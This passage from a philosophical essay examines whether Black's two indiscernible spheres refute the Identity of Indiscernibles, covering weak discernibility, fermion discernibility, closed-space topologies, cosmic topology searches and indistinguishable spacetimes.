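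Muller agrees with Hawley about the properties but denies that his argument uses them. Both properties contain names, so his rules forbid them, and philosophers turned to relations because no permitted property separates the spheres. He also repeats his reply to Hacking that assuming two spheres is not circular, because without them there would be no challenge to the principle. Muller's premise is that there are two spheres, and his conclusion adds that a permitted relation discerns them.

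This is a good answer if the principle is only that distinct objects always differ in some qualitative way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the Identity of Indiscernibles as that kind of claim, not as a claim about what explains distinctness. But Muller goes further and says that the distance relation *grounds* the distinctness of the spheres, meaning that they are two because of it. Russell objected to this kind of explanatory claim. Showing that the conclusion differs from the premise does not show that distance explains distinctness.

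Saunders suggested to Muller a way of describing the universe without assuming how many spheres it contains. The description mentions an iron sphere called "Castor" and an iron sphere called "Pollux", and leaves open whether they are the same sphere. The principle holds in either case. If Castor is at some distance from Pollux, there are two spheres, and they differ by a relation. If there is no distance between them, there is one sphere with two names.

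Muller rejects this shortcut. Even if there is no distance between Castor and Pollux, they could still be two exactly similar spheres in the same place. To rule that out, Saunders would have to assume the principle that Black was challenging.

### Wörner's test for a trivial difference

Wörner (2021), in *On making a difference*, responds to the charge of circularity in more detail. On his account, a difference between two objects is trivial if it is their distinctness itself, or if it holds partly *because* they are distinct. Plato is not a member of the set {Socrates} because he is not Socrates, so that difference between the two men is trivial.

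The same property can be trivial for one pair of things and not for another. Socrates has the property of being Socrates or green, and Plato lacks it, but only because Plato is not Socrates (neither man is green). A green cube also has this property and a red ball lacks it, but that difference is not trivial because it comes from their colours.

Whether the difference between Black's spheres is trivial depends on why the following four facts hold:

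1. Castor is two miles from Pollux.
2. Pollux is two miles from Castor.
3. Castor is not two miles from Castor.
4. Pollux is not two miles from Pollux.

Wörner thinks these facts explain why Castor, but not Pollux, has the property of being two miles from Pollux. Hawley showed that this property is distinct from the property of being two miles from Castor only because the spheres are distinct. But an explanation of why a sphere has a property need not mention what makes that property distinct from another, so Hawley's conclusion does not extend to why each sphere has the distance property it has.

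Wörner gives a similar reply to Barcan Marcus. Even if individuals must exist before they can be related, it does not follow that they are related *because* they are distinct. Castor might have to exist to be two miles from Pollux, but its distinctness from Pollux need not be part of the reason they are two miles apart.

Wörner also answers Erica Shumener, who argues that weak discernibility depends on the general fact that nothing bears the relation to itself, and that this fact depends on the distinctness of the things related. He replies that the four facts about Castor and Pollux are enough. They imply that neither sphere is two miles from itself, but the explanation does not start from a general rule about distance.

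Wörner shows that these arguments leave a gap, but not that the four facts hold independently of the spheres' distinctness. Facts 3 and 4 are the hardest for him. The natural explanation of why Castor is not two miles from Castor is that Castor is one thing in one place. A bundle theorist such as O'Leary-Hawthorne would deny fact 3, because on that view there is one sphere and it is two miles from itself. Weak discernibility cannot refute the bundle theorist, because it starts from an assumption that the theorist rejects.

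### What "discernible" means

Bas van Fraassen and Isabelle Peschard accept that the distance relation implies two objects, but in 2008 they called the word "discernible" "thoroughly misleading" for such cases. In their example, every point in space is one metre from some other point and not one metre from itself, so this description expresses no difference between the points. They add that the inference to two objects uses only the undisputed Indiscernibility of Identicals, not the Identity of Indiscernibles.

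Muller answers that the description in the objection is a property, and that he never claimed a property would separate the points. He relies on the relation between them. He thinks it is an advantage that the inference doesn't use the disputed principle, since otherwise he would be defending the principle by assuming it.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "discern", which can mean to tell which thing is which or to establish that there are two. A guest who is told that the hosts have twins who look exactly alike knows that there are two children but may be unable to say which one has just come in. The distance between Castor and Pollux is evidence that there are two spheres. Van Fraassen and Peschard are right that it does not describe a way in which one sphere is unlike the other, but Muller is also right that a philosopher can reject the demand for such a description and still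 keep a principle about qualitative difference.

According to the encyclopedia entry, the spheres are weakly discernible, but this does not affect Black's argument. Black argued against the claim that no two objects can share all their *qualitative properties*, and weak discernibility does not give the spheres different qualitative properties. The entry also argues that a non-trivial principle of weak discernibility requires no more than the weakest version of the Identity of Indiscernibles, which allows objects to differ in properties such as being two miles from Pollux. So if Black's universe is possible and contains two spheres, the middle version is false, even if Muller's version is true.

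Muller's version still has content, because it conflicts with Della Rocca's suggestion that there might be ten exactly similar spheres where Castor is and ten more where Pollux is. Distance distinguishes spheres in different groups but not spheres in the same group. Muller allows that such a pile of spheres is logically possible, thinks it is probably contrary to the laws of nature, and finds it hard to say whether it is metaphysically possible. Muller's principle might have helped Black's B, who could not explain how to rule out the extra hands.

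### How many, but not which

The distance relation can also help to distinguish two spheres from three. Sun Demirli pointed out in 2010 that three spheres at the corners of an equilateral triangle with two-mile sides are each two miles from a sphere, just as in Black's universe. To tell these cases apart, Demirli proposed a basic distance relation that holds among several objects at once. Muller thinks mass is enough. The two arrangements either differ in total mass or have the same total, in which case each sphere has half of it in one arrangement and a third in the other.

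Both proposals are more complicated than necessary, as long as nothing is two miles from itself. Consider this sentence:

There are x, y and z such that D(x, y), D(y, z) and D(x, z).

The sentence contains no names and no identity sign. It is true of the triangle but false of Black's universe, where at least two of the letters would have to stand for the same sphere, which would then have to be two miles from itself. The bundle theorist cannot use the sentence to tell the two cases apart, because one sphere in two places could take all three letters.

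Weak discernibility helps with counting the spheres, but it provides no way to pick one out. Any permitted description of Castor also fits Pollux, and Muller says that the question "Which sphere is Castor?" is meaningless if it asks for a description that only Castor fits. He draws a similar conclusion about following particles over time. If a group of exactly similar particles has the same total mass today as yesterday, one can infer that all of them are still there. But nobody can say which of today's particles was a particular one of yesterday's, since nobody could identify that particle yesterday either.

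### Distance and the length of a journey

Morganti says that the distance relation rules out both Hacking's closed universe and O'Leary-Hawthorne's sphere in two places, since nothing is at a distance from itself. This is not enough to answer Hacking, because L, who speaks for Leibniz in Hacking's paper, can describe a straight journey from the sphere back to itself instead of a distance.

Suppose the straight route out of Castor returns to Castor after two miles. No two places on that route are more than one mile apart, because a traveller can always go the shorter way round. Muller says that the length of a journey matches the distance if the traveller follows the straightest path. Here the path is straight, but the full journey is two miles long and the distance between its ends is zero.

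Let J(x, y) mean "a straight journey of two miles leads from x to y". The two universes then compare as follows.

| | Two spheres in flat space | One sphere in closed space |
|---|---|---|
| D: the distance is two miles | holds between Castor and Pollux, and from neither to itself | holds of nothing |
| J: a straight two-mile journey leads there | holds between Castor and Pollux, and from neither to itself | holds from the sphere to itself |
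| What a traveller who leaves no mark finds | an exactly similar sphere after two miles | an exactly similar sphere after two miles |

Muller claims that the four results for D are the same in a closed space as in flat space. That is true if the closed space contains two spheres two miles apart, but not in the universe Adams described on Hacking's behalf, which has only one sphere and where D does not hold at all.

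The traveller measures J, not D. After a straight journey of two miles, the traveller knows that J holds from a sphere to a sphere. To show that the spheres are weakly discernible, the traveller would also need to know that J does not hold from any sphere to itself. But that requires knowing whether the sphere at the end is the one at the start, which is what the traveller wanted to find out.

So the relation that the traveller can establish by travelling is not the one that discerns the spheres. Muller can reply that this limits what the traveller can find out but does not affect how many spheres there are. If the shape of space is a fact in its own right, which Hacking denies, then either D holds between two spheres or it does not. Weak discernibility therefore gives Hacking's opponent a reason to say that there are two spheres *once the space is known to be flat*, but no new reason to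 think that the flat description is the only correct one.

### Two electrons

Quantum mechanics provides a case that nobody had to imagine. Electrons belong to the class of particles called *fermions*, and all electrons have the same mass, charge and amount of spin. A measurement of an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Two electrons can be in the *singlet state*, which physicists write like this:

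(|up⟩|down⟩ − |down⟩|up⟩) / √2

The first place in each term belongs to particle 1 and the second to particle 2. Exchanging the particles changes only the sign of the whole expression, which affects no prediction. Each particle has a one-half probability of giving "up", and if either does, the other is certain to give "down" along the same direction. In 1988, Steven French and Michael Redhead showed more generally that similar particles in such systems have the same probabilities for every measurement, including those conditional on the other particle's result. They concluded that quantum mechanics violates even the version of the principle that counts relational properties.

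The physicist Hermann Weyl, by contrast, had thought that electrons obeyed Leibniz's principle, even though he wrote in 1928 that "one cannot demand an alibi of an electron". He connected the principle with Wolfgang Pauli's rule that no two electrons in one atom can occupy the same state. Muller and Saunders (2008), in *Discerning Fermions*, point out that this version of the rule is not generally correct. In the general version, the state of several electrons must change sign when any two are exchanged, as the singlet state does. The electrons then have no separate states to tell them apart.

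Saunders argues that the electrons are nevertheless weakly discernible by the relation "has opposite spin to". Each electron in the singlet state has opposite spin to the other but not to itself.

Neither electron has a definite spin along any direction before a measurement, so it is unclear what is opposite to what. One way around this is to use the combined spin of the pair. In the usual units, the squared length of one electron's spin is ¾. In the singlet state the two spins cancel completely, so the squared length of the combined spin is 0. Adding an electron's spin to itself doubles the length, so the square is 4 × ¾ = 3. The relation "the combined spin of x and y is zero" therefore holds between the two electrons but not between either electron and itself, and it doesn't require either to be definitely up or down.

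Muller and Saunders define relations that avoid this difficulty and prove a much more general result. They show that physically meaningful relations weakly discern any number of similar fermions in any state open to them, as long as the state space has finitely many dimensions. These relations do not depend on probabilities and do not change when the particles are exchanged. They argue that similar bosons are also discernible in all their states if relations involving probabilities are allowed. Muller and Seevinck extended the results in *Discerning elementary particles* (2009).

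Dieks and Versteegh (2007), in *Identical Quantum Particles and Weak Discernibility*, reply that the argument for fermions relies on an unstated and unjustified premise. They accept weak discernibility for Black's spheres but think that applying it to quantum particles begs the question. The calculation of combined spin compares particle 1 with particle 2 and then particle 1 with itself, which presupposes that the labels "1" and "2" stand for two objects. In Black's universe, iron fills two separate regions by stipulation. The singlet state contains two labels, but whether there is an object for each is a further question.

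Morganti makes the same point. Measurements on the pair are certain to give opposite results, but the theory as usually interpreted does not settle whether this reflects a relation that already holds between two objects. The results could instead reflect a fact about the pair as a whole that determines what will happen if someone measures it.

Muller replies that when the measurements take place far apart, each apparatus contains one particle immediately afterwards, so distance discerns the particles just as it discerns Black's spheres. Someone who thinks there was a single object without parts before the measurement must say that two parts came into existence during it and disappear as the particles spread out again. Muller adds that the mathematics of quantum mechanics already describes such systems as wholes made of subsystems, and that anyone who denies this has to reinterpret the mathematics.

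This makes the single object look awkward but not impossible. A measurement can change what it measures, so finding two separate particles afterwards does not prove there were two before. Saunders himself denies that elementary bosons are objects of the same kind as fermions. According to Muller, Saunders treats the number of photons as the level of excitation of a field, much as a bank balance of two pounds is an amount of money and not a pair of coins.

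Electrons can be described the same way in quantum field theory, which treats particles as excitations of fields and allows their number to change. Muller accepts that when the whole system is described as a single field, there are no longer two particles for a relation to discern. He would use weak discernibility wherever the concept of a particle applies, and count one field where it does not.

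## Which spaces make the two counts agree

L's one-object description must keep every general truth about the two-object universe except the disputed number. Adams's curved space keeps one of these truths, that a straight journey of a certain length leads from a sphere to a sphere. It does not keep all the others if the two spheres are in ordinary Euclidean space, but it does if they are in certain closed spaces.

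### One sphere on a closed line

The simplest space that leads from a sphere back to itself is infinite in two directions and closes up in the third, so that a straight line in that direction returns to its start after two miles. The surface of a paper tube two miles round is a two-dimensional version. Glymour's *Indistinguishable Space-Times and the Fundamental Group* describes how light from a single star there can reach an astronomer from either direction, or after winding round the tube any number of times, so that the star appears as a row of "ghost images" that grow dimmer with distance. If we unroll the space, drawing the sphere again each time the line returns to it, we get an endless row of spheres two miles apart.

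Black's universe doesn't look like that. A straight line from Castor through Pollux meets a sphere after two miles and then never meets another, whereas on the closed line it meets one after two miles, four miles, six miles and so on. We can state the difference without counting spheres:

From every sphere, some straight line reaches a sphere after two miles but not after four.

This statement is true in Black's universe and false on the closed line. It names no object and doesn't specify the number of spheres, so L has to keep it.

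Gravity also differs between the two universes. Far from Black's spheres, doubling the distance reduces their pull to about a quarter, because the pull spreads out in three directions. On the closed line it can spread without limit in only two, so doubling the distance reduces it to about half. L could write a new law of gravity to hide this difference, and even a law under which travellers fail to notice a sphere the second time they pass it. But then the descriptions would agree almost entirely because of the new laws rather than the shape of space.

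Adams's phrase for the one-globe space, "so tightly curved", is also imprecise, because a space can close up without being curved. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube doesn't stretch it, and the angles of a triangle drawn on it still add up to 180 degrees. *The Topology of the Universe* (Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *geometry* of a space, meaning local properties such as curvature, from its *topology*, which includes whether it has closed loops that can't be shrunk to a point. Flat space alone has 18 possible topologies.

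The three-dimensional counterpart of a globe's surface is a closed space that really is tightly curved. If it were two miles around, a straight line from a sphere in any direction would return to it after two miles. That is an even worse match for Black's universe, where only one direction from the centre of Castor leads to the centre of Pollux.

### Folding Black's universe

L could instead start from Black's universe and *fold* it, by treating any two places that the swap exchanges as one place. The folded universe would contain one sphere. The difficulty is that in Euclidean space every swap of the spheres leaves at least one place where it was:

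1. The midpoint between the spheres is one mile from both centres, and no other place is.
2. The swap exchanges the centres and preserves all distances, so it must send the midpoint to a place that is also one mile from both centres.
3. The swap therefore sends the midpoint to itself.

Sliding everything two miles would move every place, but it would carry Castor to Pollux and Pollux to a place with no sphere, so it isn't a swap.

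Several rearrangements of space exchange the spheres. Three kinds put everything back when repeated, and each leaves something odd in the folded space.

| Rearrangement | What stays put | What folding produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in the plane halfway between the spheres | the whole plane | half of space, ending at a mirror wall |
| Half-turn about a line through the midpoint, at right angles to the line of centres | that line | a crease, with only 180 degrees in a full circle around it |
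| Moving each place to the opposite side of the midpoint | the midpoint | a sharp point, where a small sphere drawn around it has half the usual area |

Saha, Copi and colleagues (2024), in *Cosmic topology. Part Ic. Limits on lens spaces from circle searches*, state that avoiding such places requires the group of rearrangements to be *freely acting*, which means that every rearrangement except the one that moves nothing must move every point. No group that includes a swap of two spheres in Euclidean space can meet this condition.

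The folded spaces pass the test that the closed line failed. A straight line from the sphere reaches the midpoint after one mile, turns back along itself, meets the sphere again after two miles and then never meets a sphere again. But unlike Black's universe, a folded space does not have the ordinary shape around every place. L can avoid a second sphere only by accepting a wall, a crease or a sharp point, along with a law for what happens there.

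The mirror on Hacking's half chessboard is a law for what happens at the board's diagonal edge. Reflecting the full board in its diagonal leaves every point on the diagonal in place, so folding the board turns the diagonal into an edge.

Speaker B in Black's dialogue avoided a similar difficulty by making the centre of symmetry inaccessible. If we remove that point from space, the rest folds smoothly. But the straight route from Castor to Pollux runs through the missing point, so the straight two-mile journey in Adams's version is no longer possible.

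Adams also mentions more complicated universes that seem to contain indiscernible objects. Some are symmetrical about a point, a line or a plane, and fold into spaces with a sharp point, a crease or a wall, respectively. Others repeat in every direction like "a monstrous three-dimensional wallpaper pattern". These can fold smoothly, because sliding the pattern by one repeat moves every point.

The same is true of Ayer's endless series of four sounds. Shifting the whole series by four sounds changes nothing qualitative and moves every moment, so the series folds exactly into L's circular time. Hacking's own example about time therefore passes a geometrical test that the spatial version fails for Black's spheres in Euclidean space.

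### Two pairs that match exactly

Two spheres can fold smoothly into one if their space is already closed. Suppose Castor and Pollux are on a closed line four miles long, two miles apart in either direction. Sliding everything two miles along the line swaps the spheres and moves every place. Folding the line then gives a closed line two miles long with one sphere on it.

If x is a position on the longer line, measured in miles from Castor, the folding works like this:

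- if x is less than 2, it goes to position x on the shorter line
- if x is 2 or more, it goes to position x − 2

Castor, at 0, and Pollux, at 2, both go to position 0. The places at 0.5 and 2.5 both go to 0.5. Mathematicians call this kind of rule a *covering map*. It is like winding a four-mile strip of paper twice around a drum with a two-mile circumference. The paper fits without stretching and covers every spot on the drum with two layers.

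Each place in the smaller space corresponds to two places in the larger one, and the surroundings of all three are exactly alike. Every journey in the smaller space has a step-by-step match in the larger one. Both spaces unroll into the same endless row of spheres. In either space, a straight line along the closed direction meets a sphere every two miles, so L can keep every general truth of this kind.

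The other pair uses the three-dimensional counterpart of a globe's surface, which consists of all the points at one fixed distance from a centre in four-dimensional space. Put Castor and Pollux at opposite poles, and let the space be four miles round so that they are two miles apart. The swap sends each point to the opposite one:

(w, x, y, z) → (−w, −x, −y, −z)

This rule would leave only the centre, (0, 0, 0, 0), in place, and the centre is not part of the space. Treating opposite points as one gives *projective space*, which has half the volume and contains one sphere. Saha and colleagues note that when Albert Einstein proposed a universe with the larger shape, the astronomer Willem de Sitter preferred projective space. Copi and colleagues consider neither shape clearly preferable from a modern perspective.

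This space would have given B two things the duplicated universe lacked. Its centre of symmetry lies outside the space, so no special rule is needed to make it inaccessible. The two Napoleons also have their hearts on the same side, because reversing four coordinates, unlike reversing three, doesn't turn a left glove into a right one.

The larger space in this pair has exactly the same curvature as projective space, and the two differ only in whether opposite places are two places or one. This also corrects Adams's contrast between a tightly curved space containing one globe and a Euclidean "or gently Riemannian" space containing two, where "Riemannian" means positively curved.

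Black never stated the shape of the space around the spheres. A defender of Hacking can therefore choose a closed space in which the counts agree, but an opponent can choose Euclidean space, which has no smooth one-sphere counterpart. To show that *every* universe of two indiscernible spheres has an equally good one-sphere description, L still needs mirror walls and unfamiliar laws.

### What fields and paint reveal

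The fields B relied on to show that there are two objects would not let us tell how many there are in the matching pairs. The four-mile line has twice as much iron as the two-mile line, but also twice as much space for the pull to spread through, so the pull is the same at corresponding places.

The argument works for any field whose laws relate what happens at a place only to its immediate surroundings. If a field obeys those laws in the smaller space, copying its value at each place to the two corresponding places in the larger space produces a field that also obeys them, because the surroundings match exactly. In the globe-like space, magnetic field lines cannot extend to infinity, so each sphere would need both a north and a south pole. The copying would then work as before.

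Muller's suggestion of comparing total masses doesn't help either. The totals differ, but to find the total, an inhabitant must add up the mass in every place without counting any place twice. That requires knowing whether the iron two miles away is the iron already counted.

The match fails in quantum theory. Copi and colleagues explain that a closed space affects the energy of the fields in it, much as two metal plates do in the Casimir effect. The energy depends on which waves fit into the space. A wave four miles long fits round the longer line, with a crest at Castor and a trough at Pollux, but not round the shorter one. We can stipulate in classical physics that no such wave is present, but in quantum theory the mere possibility of such a wave affects the energy of empty space.

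Ignoring the iron, this energy density for a field of massless particles is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the distance around the closed direction. It is therefore 16 times as strong on the two-mile line as on the four-mile line. The two world models don't agree under the same quantum laws, but they can still agree if L gives them different ones.

A visitor can distinguish the models much more simply by painting the nearest sphere red and setting off along the closed line.

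| | Two spheres, four-mile line | One sphere, two-mile line |
|---|---|---|
| A lone visitor finds, after two miles | a clean sphere | a red sphere |
| A lone visitor finds, after four miles | a red sphere | a red sphere |
| A visitor with an exact twin on the other side finds, after two miles | a red sphere | no twin exists, and the visitor finds a red sphere |

A lone visitor doesn't need paint, since looking along the line would show them an image of the back of their own head, two miles away on the shorter line and four miles away on the longer one. But a lone visitor makes Castor and Pollux discernible. If the visitor has a twin, both paint their spheres red and set off in the same direction around the line. They stay two miles apart, and each finds the red sphere that the other painted.

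*Reckoning the Shape of Everything* (Magnus 2004) describes the same problem with planets. An astronaut flies straight away from Earth and arrives at a planet exactly like it. Space may be a cube whose opposite faces are joined, so that this planet is Earth, or it may be larger, with everything in it repeated. The astronaut could ask the people back home whether they saw anyone arrive, but they would say yes in either case, because in the larger space the other planet also sent out an astronaut.

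Magnus argues that scientists should still prefer the smaller space, because the larger one needs a "rule of repetition" to keep the planets alike. In one version of the argument, the larger-space theory is logically stronger because it adds this rule to the same topology. That can't be right as stated, because a logically stronger theory implies the weaker one, and these theories contradict each other about how many planets there are.

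The need for a rule matters more if some events happen by chance. Suppose the visitor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to paint the sphere red or blue. In the one-sphere model, the sphere two miles on will certainly be the chosen colour. In the two-sphere model, if the twins' coins are independent, the chance of a match is one half, and the chance of ten matches in a row is 1 in 1,024. A long run of matches would be strong evidence for one sphere, unless a law makes the twins' coins agree.

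Magnus considers the reply that a deterministic universe needs no law of repetition, because the two halves only have to start out alike. He answers that such a beginning would be as odd as the law. That may be a reason to think a two-sphere universe is unlikely, but it does not show that one is impossible. The objection is also weaker for two plain spheres than for two planets full of people, because much less has to match.

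### Searching for repeated images

Astronomers have looked for evidence that our own universe loops back on itself. Magnus quotes the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild, who in 1900 imagined finding endless identical copies of the Milky Way, each in its own cube of space. Schwarzschild thought we would be happier treating the copies as illusory and supposing that anyone who left a cube through one side would re-enter it through the opposite side.

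Copi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a single cactus that looks like an endless array of cacti, because its light reaches the observer by many routes. Repeated images of a galaxy are hard to recognise because they show it at different ages and from different angles. Light that took a longer route left the galaxy earlier and from a different side.

The cosmic microwave background avoids much of this problem because all its light set out when the young universe first became transparent, and so has travelled for nearly the same time. This light reaches us from a sphere centred on us, called the *last scattering surface*. The sphere's diameter is about 28 gigaparsecs, or roughly 91 billion light years (Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues, 2026, *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe*).

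To see how the search works, imagine unrolling a closed universe, so that copies of the observer appear in it, each at the centre of its own last scattering surface. If the nearest copy is closer than one diameter, its surface and ours cross in a circle. Since the copy is really the same observer, that observer sees the circle twice, in two directions, with nearly the same pattern of warmer and cooler spots around it. In flat space, the apparent size of the circle depends on the distance to the copy:

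cos(angular radius of the circle) = distance to the nearest copy / diameter of the surface

A copy at a distance of 80 per cent of the diameter would produce circles with an angular radius of about 37 degrees. At 98.5 per cent, the radius would be about 10 degrees.

Searches of maps from the WMAP and Planck satellites found no significant matches. Copi and colleagues conclude that the shortest route round the universe and back to us must be longer than about 98.5 per cent of the diameter. Correlations across the whole sky can persist even when no circles are visible, and the Planck team used them to raise the limit to about 103 per cent for some topologies. For two flat closed spaces, Mihaylov and colleagues calculate that a perfect three-dimensional map of matter could detect topology on scales up to 25 per cent larger than the microwave background alone can.

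These limits apply only to routes that pass through our location. In some flat closed spaces, the shortest loop elsewhere could be as little as a sixth as long as the shortest one through us, and in one unusual case there is no such lower bound. The searches have not ruled out de Sitter's projective space either. Saha and colleagues study a family of spaces formed by counting every p evenly related points of the globe-like space as one, with projective space as the case where p is 2. If curvature accounts for about 5 per cent of the universe's density budget, p can be as high as 9, and with less curvature it can be higher.

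Matched circles would show that the contents of space repeat, but a larger universe with exactly duplicated contents would produce the same circles. Saha and colleagues say that the copies "have no independent existence", but this is part of the hypothesis under test, and the circles could not establish it. To conclude that there is one region and not two, an astronomer also needs a reason to think that separate regions would not match so closely, which the argument from chance provides.

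### Universes that no observer can tell apart

So far, the two counts have agreed only when every observer has a twin. In an expanding universe, they can also agree because light never has time to travel all the way round. Glymour contrasts this with Newtonian physics, where even a slow traveller could eventually discover the topology of space. In general relativity, space can expand so fast that some regions remain out of reach for ever.

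Glymour calls two spacetimes *indistinguishable* if, for every observer in one, there is an observer in the other whose observable past has exactly the same structure, and vice versa. The observers may live for ever. One of Glymour's results is that no observer can tell whether they inhabit the globe-like space or projective space if no ray of light ever gets more than a quarter of the way round the globe-like space, which is the larger of the two.

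Malament gives a simpler example with one dimension of space. The universe is an endless line that expands so quickly that even an immortal observer can see only a stretch of fixed width, after we factor out the expansion. If we cut out a strip of that width and join its edges, we get a closed universe. No observer in either universe can see far enough to tell whether the line closes. Malament distinguishes such cases from attempts to defend an unusual topology by supposing that all events have distant duplicates, because Glymour's examples let us keep our usual physical theories.

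Suppose light never travels far enough for anyone to see both Castor and Pollux. A lone visitor who paints Castor red will never find out whether there is a clean sphere on the other side of the universe, so the visitor's observations fit both the one-sphere and the two-sphere model. The agreement holds in only one direction, though, because an observer beside Pollux would see a clean sphere, which nobody could see in a universe whose only sphere is red.

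Malament defines a weaker, one-way kind of indistinguishability that fits this case. One spacetime is *weakly indistinguishable* from another if everything that any observer in the first could see by any moment also occurs in the observable past of someone in the second. Malament argued that nearly every spacetime is weakly indistinguishable from some different spacetime. The construction joins the observable pasts of many observers in a chain and fills the gaps with extra spacetime. The result can have a different overall structure, yet it contains everything that each original observer could have seen.

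Malament only sketched this argument. Manchak (2008) settled the conjecture and strengthened the result, concluding that the global structure of every cosmological model seems underdetermined. Norton (2009), in *The Inductive Significance of Observationally Indistinguishable Spacetimes*, replies that these results rule out only *deducing* the structure of spacetime from what we observe. They leave open whether the evidence could make one structure more reasonable to believe than another.

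## Whether the number is a fact when all observations agree

Norton replied that observers who cannot deduce the structure of their universe may still have good reason to believe one account of it. This assumes that there is a fact about which account is right, which the matching closed spaces put in doubt. Suppose that K, from Hacking's exchange, believes in the four-mile closed line with Castor and Pollux on it, while L believes in the two-mile line with one sphere. The laws are classical and there are no visitors, so no observation from inside the universe could favour either description.

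K and L might disagree about a fact that nobody could discover. Perhaps only L's description can be true, because K has added a sphere that makes no difference to anything. Or K and L might be describing the same universe in different words.

### Number as a basic fact

K can state the disagreement with the sentence "There are spheres x and y, and x is not y." This sentence names no object and, apart from the word "sphere", uses only the ideas of existence and identity. Anyone who thinks it is neither true nor false has to find something unclear in one of those ideas.

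The number of spheres also has a better claim to be a fact than absolute location, which many philosophers dismiss. In *The Triviality of the Identity of Indiscernibles*, Elgin discusses Tim Maudlin's argument that we are not ignorant of our location in absolute space, even though nothing would look different if everything in the universe were four feet to the left. Maudlin cannot find a sentence that expresses such ignorance. He can say that his desk is here, but he knows that this is true. Elgin argues that we cannot express ignorance about *which* of two indiscernible spheres is which, for much the same reason.

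Someone living on a closed line can easily express ignorance about how many spheres there are, because they can say "There is exactly one sphere" and understand the sentence without knowing whether it is true. Maudlin's argument therefore gives no reason to dismiss the number of spheres along with absolute location.

K can also appeal to what would happen if the symmetry were broken. If a lone visitor painted a sphere red and walked on for two miles, the next sphere would be clean in K's universe and red in L's. K can say that the universes already differ in this way, just as salt and sand differ in solubility even if nobody puts them in water. L can reply that K's case involves more than a visitor arriving, because the amount of space and iron also doubles. K and L therefore disagree about what would count as a visitor arriving while everything else stayed the same, and K's argument will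 persuade only someone who already thinks the universes differ before the visit.

Adams thought the difference between one globe and two could be real in its own right, and he did not try to derive it from anything else. K can do the same, but then has to say where to stop accepting unexplained differences in number.

### Twenty spheres in one place

Michael Della Rocca pressed this point in 2005. According to an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he asks us to suppose that where we think there is one sphere, there are really many, all exactly alike, in exactly the same place and with exactly the same parts. Because they share their iron, twenty such spheres would weigh the same as one rather than twenty times as much, so no measurement could reveal the extra spheres.

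Della Rocca challenges people who reject the Identity of Indiscernibles to explain why there could not be twenty spheres where Castor is. The suggestion seems absurd, but if Castor and Pollux can be two without any qualitative difference, it is not obvious what rules it out.

K can answer that a sphere is nothing more than its parts in a certain arrangement, so things with the same parts in the same place are one thing. This narrower principle rules out the twenty spheres but allows Castor and Pollux, because each has its own iron. Della Rocca replies that K has now admitted that distinctness needs an explanation. Parts cannot explain the distinctness of simples, which have none. He argues that K would need the Identity of Indiscernibles itself to rule out twenty indiscernible simples in one place.

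The encyclopedia entry suggests that K could treat the distinctness of simples as a brute fact, one with no explanation. K could still hold that most facts have explanations, except those about the basic things on which everything else depends. On this view, the number of spheres depends on how the simples are arranged and how many there are, which depends on nothing further.

Explanation can reasonably stop here, and stopping here does not force K to take seriously the idea of twenty simples in one place. Simples have no smaller parts to share, so if each had its own mass, we could detect the extra ones by weighing them. Only simples that added nothing to any measurement would escape detection, and K has no reason to believe in those. But Della Rocca wants to know what *makes* the number one instead of twenty, and evidence about the number does not answer that question. In *The Identity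 of Indiscernibles and the Articulability of Concepts*, he defends this demand against the philosopher Robin Jeshion, arguing that it is natural to ask why our concepts of an object and of a region of space have the features they do.

K's position is more awkward on the closed line, where the second sphere has its own iron but also adds two miles of space, so nobody inside can detect it by weighing. K has to accept that the number of spheres is both unexplained and undetectable. That is consistent, but it makes L's description look attractive.

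### The case for the leaner description

L can account for everything on K's line with half as much iron and half as much space. Murphy (2025), in *Haecceitism and Symmetry-Breaking*, lists reasons for denying that thisness is fundamental: the denial gives a simpler account of the world, and thisnesses seem undetectable and physically redundant. L can give the same reasons for denying K's second sphere. L also doesn't have to explain what makes two spheres distinct, since L holds that there is only one.

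These are good reasons for someone on a closed line to believe there is one sphere. They do not show that two are impossible, because the simplest account of the evidence can be false. To show that, L needs something like Della Rocca's principle that whenever things are distinct, something explains why. Della Rocca recognises that many philosophers will not accept a principle that strong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

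L also has to decide when to stop removing duplicates. If a single iron sphere, a mile in diameter, were alone in Euclidean space, its left and right halves would share every qualitative property, and so would any two points at the same distance from its centre. If L merged everything that matched, all the points at a given distance from the centre would become one point. Space would be a line with one end, and the sphere would be its first half mile. The same rule would leave no spheres in Black's universe, where L wanted to show that there is one.

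L could adopt the rule that places merge only when merging leaves the surroundings of each place unchanged. Merging would then stop at one sphere, because every symmetry of a one-sphere universe leaves the sphere's centre fixed. But the rule would also prevent L from merging Black's spheres in Euclidean space, because every symmetry that swaps them leaves the midpoint between them fixed. L would have to accept two indiscernible spheres there.

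Leibniz avoided the difficulty about halves and points by applying his principle only to substances, the basic things that have properties. If L adopts this restriction and counts whole spheres as substances, L can merge Castor with Pollux without merging the two halves of Castor. But L then needs a reason to treat spheres as basic even though they have parts.

### Geometry as a convention

If neither K nor L can show that the other is wrong, they may not be disagreeing about the universe at all. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré took a view like this of geometry. In *Science and Hypothesis*, published in 1902, he imagined a world inside a large ball, hottest at the centre and at absolute zero on the boundary. Everything in it expands and shrinks with temperature by the same proportion and adjusts at once. If the ball has radius R, a ruler that is one foot long at the centre has this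 length, in feet, at a distance r from the centre:

1 − r²/R²

Halfway to the boundary the ruler is nine inches long, and nine-tenths of the way there it is a little over two inches. The inhabitants shrink along with their rulers, so they take smaller and smaller steps and never reach the boundary. If light also bends in a suitable way, all their measurements fit an infinite space with a non-Euclidean geometry. Someone could instead describe the space as finite and Euclidean, with a law about temperature that explains the measurements.

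Poincaré concluded that neither geometry is truer than the other. Observation tests geometry only together with physical laws, so anyone who changes the geometry can change the laws to compensate. He thought we choose a geometry for convenience. L relies on the same freedom to give Hacking's single drop new laws of perception.

However, Poincaré's two descriptions have the same number of things. Each place in the finite ball corresponds to exactly one place in the infinite space, so if the ball contains two stones, the infinite space contains two stones. By contrast, two places on K's line correspond to one on L's. Someone could accept that lengths are conventional and still think that the number of spheres is a fact.

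Hans Reichenbach developed Poincaré's idea in the 1920s and extended it to closed spaces. He allowed that someone could describe one place as two exact duplicates, but this description would require something much like Magnus's rule of repetition, because events in the two places would have to match even though no influence passed between them.

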